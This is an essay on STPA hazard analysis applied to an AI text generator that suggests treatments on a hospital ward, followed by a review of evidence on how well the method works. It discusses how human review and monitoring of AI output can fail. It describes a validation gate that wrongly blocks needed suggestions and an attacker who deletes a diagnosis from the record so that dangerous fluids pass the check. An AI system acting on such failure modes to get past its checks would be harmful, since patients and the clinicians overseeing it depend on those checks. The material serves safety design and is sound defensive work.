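All of this assumes that having a person who can reject bad advice improves the outcome. That depends on how often the person rejects wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones.

Suppose the text generator makes 100 suggestions and ten are wrong. A clinician rejects six of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones. If each of those nine rejections leads to a worse decision, the patients end up with 13 wrong decisions (four that the clinician let through and nine new ones). Without the clinician, there would have been ten. If the clinician had rejected only three of the right suggestions, there would have been seven.

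When 10% of suggestions are wrong, the clinician has to reject wrong ones at more than nine times the rate of right ones to reduce the number of errors. If the system improves until only 2% are wrong, the required ratio rises to 49. Improving the system therefore makes the clinician's job harder, and it also gives them less practice at spotting mistakes.

This calculation does not justify removing the clinician from the ward's process. It treats all errors as equal, but giving fluids to someone with severe heart failure is far worse than calling the critical-care team unnecessarily. It also ignores that a clinician who rejects a right suggestion may choose something just as good. It does show why "a human reviews every output" is not evidence of safety until somebody has measured both rates.

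The records of what staff did in the Veterans Affairs and care-management cases can't show automation bias or rule it out, because they don't show what the same doctors would have decided without the software. At the Veterans Affairs department, clinicians overrode most of the alerts they received, which hardly looks like blind trust in the software. In the care-management case, doctors barely changed who got a place.

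A hospital could test this by writing a set of cases, some with a right suggestion and some with a wrong one, and randomly assigning clinicians to see each case with or without the suggestion. If clinicians who see a wrong suggestion make more mistakes than those who see none, the difference measures the harm from following it. The same comparison for right suggestions measures the benefit. The hospital should give clinicians about as much time as they have on the ward, because unlimited time would hide the problem.

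### Every safeguard is another controller

A safeguard becomes part of the control structure, so it can also issue unsafe control actions. Yining Hong, Christopher Timperley and Christian Kästner show this in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, where they count anything that enforces a constraint as a controller, including training and human oversight. In one of their examples of an unsafe control action, a check on a system's output suppresses correct answers.

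Their main case is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest its stakeholders, what each could lose and which hazards might lead to those losses. For 20 kinds of stakeholder, it helped them find 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They then looked for controllers that would prevent a hazard, make it less likely, reduce its chance of causing a loss, or make the loss less severe.

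One controller they chose was a dashboard on which an operator could monitor the assistant. To test it, they asked six questions. Could a hazard arise if a control action is:

1. absent?
2. incorrect?
3. mistimed?
4. in the wrong sequence?
5. prolonged?
6. stopped early?

These categories divide the handbook's four further, separating timing from order and stopping too soon from lasting too long. The analysis showed that their idea for monitoring was naive. Nothing ensured that the operator would look at the dashboard regularly, notice a problem, or keep looking after too many notifications. They added automated alerts, a process for removing false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

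The case is a demonstration with no comparison group, so it can't show that the six questions find more than an experienced engineer would. Some of the 50 hazards are also doubtful. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution rather than a dangerous state, and it leads almost automatically to the dashboard they later designed. The valuable part is the second look at their own safeguard, which teams can do without a language model.

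### A gate for the ward's summaries

CC-2 requires something to check each treatment suggestion before it appears. Suppose the hospital installs a validation gate, a program that compares the text generator's suggestion with the patient's diagnoses, allergies and current drugs. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the suggestion. The six questions, applied to "block the suggestion", give the following:

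| Question | Unsafe control action by the gate | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | It does not block fluids for a patient with severe heart failure | H-2 |
| Incorrect | It blocks the suggestion to call the critical-care team while the patient is deteriorating | H-4 |
| Mistimed | It blocks a dangerous suggestion after the clinician has read it and ordered the treatment | H-2 |
| Wrong sequence | It approves a draft before the text generator changes the suggestion to a dangerous one | H-2 |
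| Prolonged | It keeps blocking a needed treatment after a pharmacist has removed a mistaken allergy from the record | H-4 |
| Stopped early | It lifts the block when the record system restarts, while the conflict remains | H-2 |

The second row deserves the most attention, because a gate that blocks too much may look cautious. Suppose six of the 116 suggestions are dangerous for the patient. The gate stops five of them, and also blocks 11 of the other 110 by mistake. If its mistakes fall evenly across patients, between one and two of those 11 will be for patients who are deteriorating, since 18 of the 116 alerts are true. The real number would probably be higher, because the sickest patients tend to have the most diagnoses and drugs, and so the most possible conflicts.

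If the gate blocks the whole summary, the clinician may never learn that the model raised an alert for one of those patients, so a safeguard against H-2 can cause H-1. The gate should therefore remove only the suggestion and leave the alert and the readings on the screen, with a line that gives the reason, such as "suggestion withheld: possible conflict with heart failure". It should never block a suggestion to call for help, because no diagnosis makes it dangerous for a specialist to look at a patient.

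Most of the other rows also lead to design changes. The screen should show nothing from the text generator until the check is complete. If the check exceeds a time limit, the clinician should see the alert without a suggestion. The gate should check the final text, and check it again whenever the record changes. After a restart, it should treat every suggestion as unchecked.

The control structure also needs to include the gate. Someone has to write its rules, and the hospital's pharmacists are the natural choice. They need feedback on suggestions the gate wrongly blocked and on those it wrongly allowed, so they should see the suggestions that clinicians ordered despite a block and a sample of those the gate let through. Without the sample, they would hear only about blocks that clinicians objected to, and they would probably loosen the rules.

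The pharmacists are now controllers too, so an analyst could ask the six questions about them, and so on without end. The analyst can reasonably stop when the next safeguard would fail for the same reason as the last one. If an attacker deleted the heart failure from the patient's record, the gate would pass the fluids, and so would a second program that read the same record. A nurse who asks the patient about heart trouble before starting the drip uses a different source, and asking takes half a minute. Some patients will be too confused to answer, so the nurse also needs to know whom to call.

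## How well the method works

There is a fair amount of evidence on whether STPA finds hazards that other methods miss. There is less on whether a second team would find the same hazards or whether the results lead anyone to change a design, and almost none on whether using STPA reduces harm to people.

### Finding what other methods miss

Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. Both helped to create STPA, so tests by other people are especially useful.

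Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system (a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning system). The groups rotated so that each method was used on each system once. After a short training session in each method, a group had two hours to list the software's safety requirements.

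| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of all types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

The first row adds up to 100%, so it apparently shows each method's share of everything the students wrote down, rather than its share of the requirements that matter. A method that encourages people to write a lot will do well on that measure. STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. Each group handed in one joint list, so the comparison is based on nine lists, three for each method.

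*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) summarises a more demanding test, which Thomas presented in 2020. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system with automation and human operators. None of them knew that the system had already had serious incidents in use. Only STPA identified the critical design flaws behind those incidents, which included automation that was unsafe in certain circumstances and unwritten assumptions about the operators. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or how many of each team's findings were unimportant.

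In another comparison they describe, one expert team used STPA and another used functional hazard analysis to examine an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. Functional hazard analysis is a standard aviation method, used to examine what happens if an aircraft can't do something it has to do. It missed five of nine kinds of unsafe coordination between controllers entirely, and in the other four it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA identified. However, the nine kinds appear to come from work on extending STPA to coordination, which would have put the older method at a disadvantage.

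STPA has not clearly outperformed some newer methods that also examine a whole system. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared it with two of them, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods' predictions showed only a weak to moderate match with a reference standard, with no statistically significant difference between them. STPA's advantage may therefore be over methods that look for broken parts, rather than over any method that considers people and software together. The handbook's claim also doesn't extend to security. After finishing STPA-Sec on their model ship, Torkildson and colleagues found further threats using a data-flow diagram.

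### The aviation authorities' study

Thomas and Van Houdt summarise the comparisons as background to their main subject, a joint project by experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Brazil's civil aviation agency (ANAC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and NASA. About 20 people took part, and more than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

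The participants learned STPA in workshops and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. They compared their results with the accepted results, and then with safety events in operation that neither they nor the original teams had known about. They reported finding real flaws that professional teams had overlooked in designs, requirements, operations and the way people interact with automation.

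Thomas and Van Houdt then surveyed them. On every question, more than two-thirds gave the same answer. All who answered said that STPA adds something to current practice and thought it a stronger way to identify and document assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would be more reliable than current methods at catching the problems of the 737 MAX, the Boeing airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019.

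The 737 MAX answer is the weakest of these results because the participants discussed what had gone wrong before they judged whether STPA would have found it. The other results are good evidence that experienced regulators found the method useful, but the study's findings are survey answers, not counts of the flaws each method found or missed. Thomas co-developed STPA. The agencies took no official position, and nobody tried the method on a full certification project.

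The participants recommended such trials, along with training and official guidance. One obstacle, they said, is that a manufacturer has little reason to show a regulator what a new method has found, since new concerns can delay certification. Some staff in the FAA's earlier training classes liked STPA but were unsure how a regulator would use it.

### Do analysts agree?

A regulator who receives an STPA needs to know how much of it depends on the analyst. In the study by Hulme and colleagues, participants applied the methods on two separate occasions, and their second results agreed only weakly to moderately with their first.

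The nearest evidence on whether different analysts agree concerns CAST, which analysts use after a loss. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton made 360 comparisons of analyses by 30 experts. The correlations were again weak to moderate, although CAST did significantly better than two other accident methods. Analysts using STPA may agree less, because they must imagine the losses that CAST analysts can read about.

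Thomas and Van Houdt report a more encouraging result. People with standard STPA training consistently found the known flaws in an aircraft's engine control system that several organisations have used as a test case. Both results could be right if analysts tend to find the same serious flaws but differ on the many others they list.

Some disagreement is also only a matter of wording. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that performs STPA with language models. An early version reported 100% disagreement between models because they had named the same controllers differently. A comparison by meaning later found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches than a comparison by shared words. Two teams on the ward might similarly write "the clinician does not call the critical-care team" and "the doctor fails to escalate". Comparing the safeguards the teams recommend would be more useful.

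### A standard, and a project that fell short of it

Specifying what every analysis must contain can make results depend less on the analyst. SAE International's 42-page *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307, 2025) defines the terms, the steps, the order of activities and the documents a team has to produce. Governments and companies can require the standard in contracts, and suppliers can use it to help show that they meet rules on safety or security engineering.

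Mark Vernacchia chaired the J3307 task force, which drew on people from more than 47 companies over five years. Vernacchia (2025) explains in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that the standard gives objectives, activities and required deliverables for each part of the four steps. It also covers how to choose participants, the role of an experienced facilitator, and an implementation plan for the project. An older companion document, SAE International's J3187, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), recommends how to do what J3307 requires.

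An auditor can use J3307 to check whether a team did the work, but it is harder to check whether the team thought of the right things.

Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, give an account of a project that had more basic problems. A government had paid a talented team of engineers to apply STPA to an important information system. After several years, the work was not producing what its sponsor expected. The auditors reviewed the documents, interviewed staff and scored the project on 70 items from J3307:

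| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Not addressed | 57 |
| Partially addressed | 10 |
| Mostly addressed | 1 |
| Fully addressed | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and an implementation plan. They acknowledge that J3307 came out only in March 2025, so the team could hardly have followed it from the start.

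They say the audit helped explain a lack of progress that people might otherwise have blamed on "STPA doesn't work". They are probably right about this project, since the team had barely done STPA. The explanation is less satisfactory as a general defence of the method, because Young created STPA-Sec, and if its creators can attribute every disappointing project to poor execution, no project can be evidence against the method. Auditing successful projects with the same worksheet would help test the explanation. If those also scored badly, conformity with J3307 would not explain the difference.

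The audit also suggests that STPA is hard to learn from a book. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large projects. A hospital may struggle to find or afford such a person. Thomas and Young give a more hopeful example. The US Air Force trained a team, worked with a facilitator and applied STPA to an AI-flown aircraft in about one to two weeks before a flight test.

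### Design changes and losses

Several companies have changed designs because of STPA. Rolls-Royce applied it to an engine control system that had already passed the standard reviews and two years of flight testing. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the analysis found a single cause that could produce a catastrophic failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to late design changes. Boeing used STPA on a system that moves an aircraft's controls automatically during test flights. Although the company had used the system before, the analysis led it to add requirements, software updates and procedures.

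These cases show the results can be specific enough to act on. They don't show how often that happens, because they come from a selection of 60 published evaluations and uses, and companies are more likely to publish successes. Some claims also conflict with the Stuttgart experiment. The defence company L3Harris reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques, but the students in the experiment took longest with STPA. Experience may explain some of the difference.

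The closest evidence about losses also involves engine controls. Other aircraft had systems with the same intended functions as the one Rolls-Royce analysed, and the FAA approved those systems without STPA. Twice, both engines of such an aircraft shut down unexpectedly. Thomas and Van Houdt say the shutdowns happened exactly as the earlier analysis had predicted, and that the changes made after the second event matched its recommendations.

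This suggests that STPA could have prevented the shutdowns. But an analysis that lists dozens of causes has many chances to include the right one, so it would also help to know how many of the others have ever occurred.

No study described here compares accident rates with and without STPA, and such a study would be difficult in aviation. Suppose a fleet has one serious accident per million flights, and STPA would halve the rate. If two fleets each fly a million times a year, the one without STPA has a 37% chance of an accident-free year and the one with it has a 61% chance. A year's record would therefore be weak evidence of which fleet was safer. A hospital could learn more quickly, because late reviews are far more common than air crashes. It could make the changes on some wards before others, in random order, and count the deteriorating patients whom nobody reviewed in time.

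### How much of this concerns AI or security

Nearly all the comparative evidence comes from other kinds of system. The collision warning system in the Stuttgart experiment is the most similar to the ward's text generator, because it advises pilots, who then have to act. But it issues a small set of defined warnings, while the text generator can mislead a clinician in ways that nobody has listed.

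The direct evidence on AI is mostly demonstrations. Rismani and colleagues found UCAs in three AI systems but did not compare the method with another, and the Air Force example includes no results. For STPA-Sec, the evidence is one wargame, in which the defenders anticipated ten of the 21 attacks. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer applied STPA to a flight management system, then successfully proposed it as an alternative way to comply with an aviation security standard. That is evidence that the people responsible for certification found the method adequate, but not that it stops more attacks.

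The case for using STPA-Sec on a system like the ward's therefore rests partly on analogy. The analogy is reasonable for late alerts, confused users and missing feedback, which also occur in aircraft, but weaker for misleading text and attackers who adapt.

### Ranking a long list without probabilities

Even a hospital that accepts the analogy has to decide what to fix first. The ward's map has about 15 control actions, and checking each against the four categories gives about 60 combinations. With three contexts for each, there would be about 180 candidate UCAs, and STPA doesn't assign a probability to any of them.

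Defenders reply that the probabilities in other methods are often unreliable. One participant in the aviation study said it was misleading to put a number on human performance, because the number leaves out the circumstances. New technology may also lack the records needed to calculate a rate. These are good reasons not to invent numbers, but the hospital still can't pay for 180 remedies at once.

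Gregorian and Yoo (2021) propose a compromise in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT. Safety engineers often use a risk matrix, a grid that plots the severity of an outcome against its probability. Gregorian and Yoo replace probability with the effectiveness of the safeguards, using levels that distinguish design changes, ways of detecting and responding to a problem, and training and procedures. They tried the matrix on a future military helicopter, ranking individual scenarios in one version and hazards in another.

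Ranking dangers by the safeguards against them helps because a team usually knows which safeguards it has. The hospital would look first at dangers that only a training course now prevents. But the ranking doesn't account for how often each danger arises. If training is the only protection against both a summary that leaves out heart failure and an attacker who deletes the diagnosis, the two get the same rank, although one may happen every week and the other never. If the hospital has incident reports, it could use them to separate the two.

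### Can anyone find every hazard in advance?

A ranked list can still be incomplete, because analysts can always miss a context. Researchers have paid little explicit attention to how to validate a hazard analysis, according to *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a thesis that works towards a validation framework for STPA.

Two teams working independently could give a rough estimate of how many UCAs have been missed. Suppose one team finds 40 UCAs on the ward, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the UCAs on the ward, the total is about 60. The teams found 50 between them, so about ten remain. This estimate will be too low if some UCAs are hard for anyone to see, because both teams will tend to miss the same ones.

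In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that a complete analysis is impossible. He credits STPA with transforming safety engineering but says it assumes that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios while they design a system. In his view this no longer holds, because AI components change their behaviour, working conditions shift, and people's understanding of the situation differs from the program's model of it. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 30 yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion.

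He therefore wants systems to check themselves while they run. Designers would define a limited number of operating scenarios and the state each part should be in during each scenario. If the parts no longer matched the scenario, the system would suspend normal operation. If it couldn't determine which scenario applied, it would allow only conservative actions.

The large number of states is less of a problem than it seems, because an analyst doesn't go through them one at a time. The single statement "The clinician does not call the critical-care team while the patient is deteriorating" covers a vast number of them. But the analyst has to know which condition matters, and that knowledge can go out of date. If, a year later, the ward starts taking patients straight from surgery, perhaps nobody will think to revisit the analysis.

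Harel's leading example is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. It happened after someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit that held a target's coordinates, and the unit reset and gave its own position instead. An analyst could have asked in advance what would happen if someone sent coordinates just after a reset, so the accident doesn't show that design-time analysis is hopeless. It is better evidence for Harel's recommendation to check that a device's mode fits the task.

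People already use STPA after the design stage. Thomas and Van Houdt describe work by MIT and the airline Alitalia that turned assumptions made during an aircraft's development into warning signs to watch for in operation. The ward could likewise record that the analysis assumed no surgical patients, and assign someone to notice when that changes.

This deals only with assumptions that somebody wrote down. Harel's fallback to conservative actions is attractive for unwritten assumptions, but the ward has no obviously conservative setting. Suspending the alerts would stop bad advice but also leave patients unnoticed. Someone would have to analyse the fallback before the ward relied on it, and Harel accepts that his extension makes the analysis considerably more complex.

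### Language models as assistants

More complex analysis means more work, and several teams have tried giving some of it to language models. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner judged the models effective at working through a checklist of possible UCAs, based on their experience rather than measurement. Qi and colleagues tried several ways of dividing STPA between people and language models. According to *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), the models in their study produced inaccurate and inconsistent statements, and human experts still had to complement the analysis.

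*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA category. The language model must fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a category. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 UCAs per system.

To test coverage, the researchers had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 principles for such tools appeared in the result. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15. The researchers had derived the principles themselves, using STPA, and a program checked for them by searching the text for matching words. The test therefore shows that the choice of model matters, but not whether either pair would find the hazards that an expert would. The researchers also report that an earlier apparent jump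 to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* warns of an "illusion of completeness", because a long and fluent list looks finished. It recommends comparing a model's output with experienced analysts' work, and measuring the known hazards the model misses, the false ones it adds and the time experts need to check the output. Checking could take more time than the model saves. If a model produced 180 UCAs for the ward and an expert took five minutes to check each one, the review would take 15 hours, and the expert might never look for what was missing from the list.

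The blind test with the cooling system would also work for language models. Researchers could give a model a description of a system whose later incidents they know about, and check whether the model identifies the causes. The incidents would have to be unpublished, because a model trained on the accident report could repeat its findings without doing any analysis.
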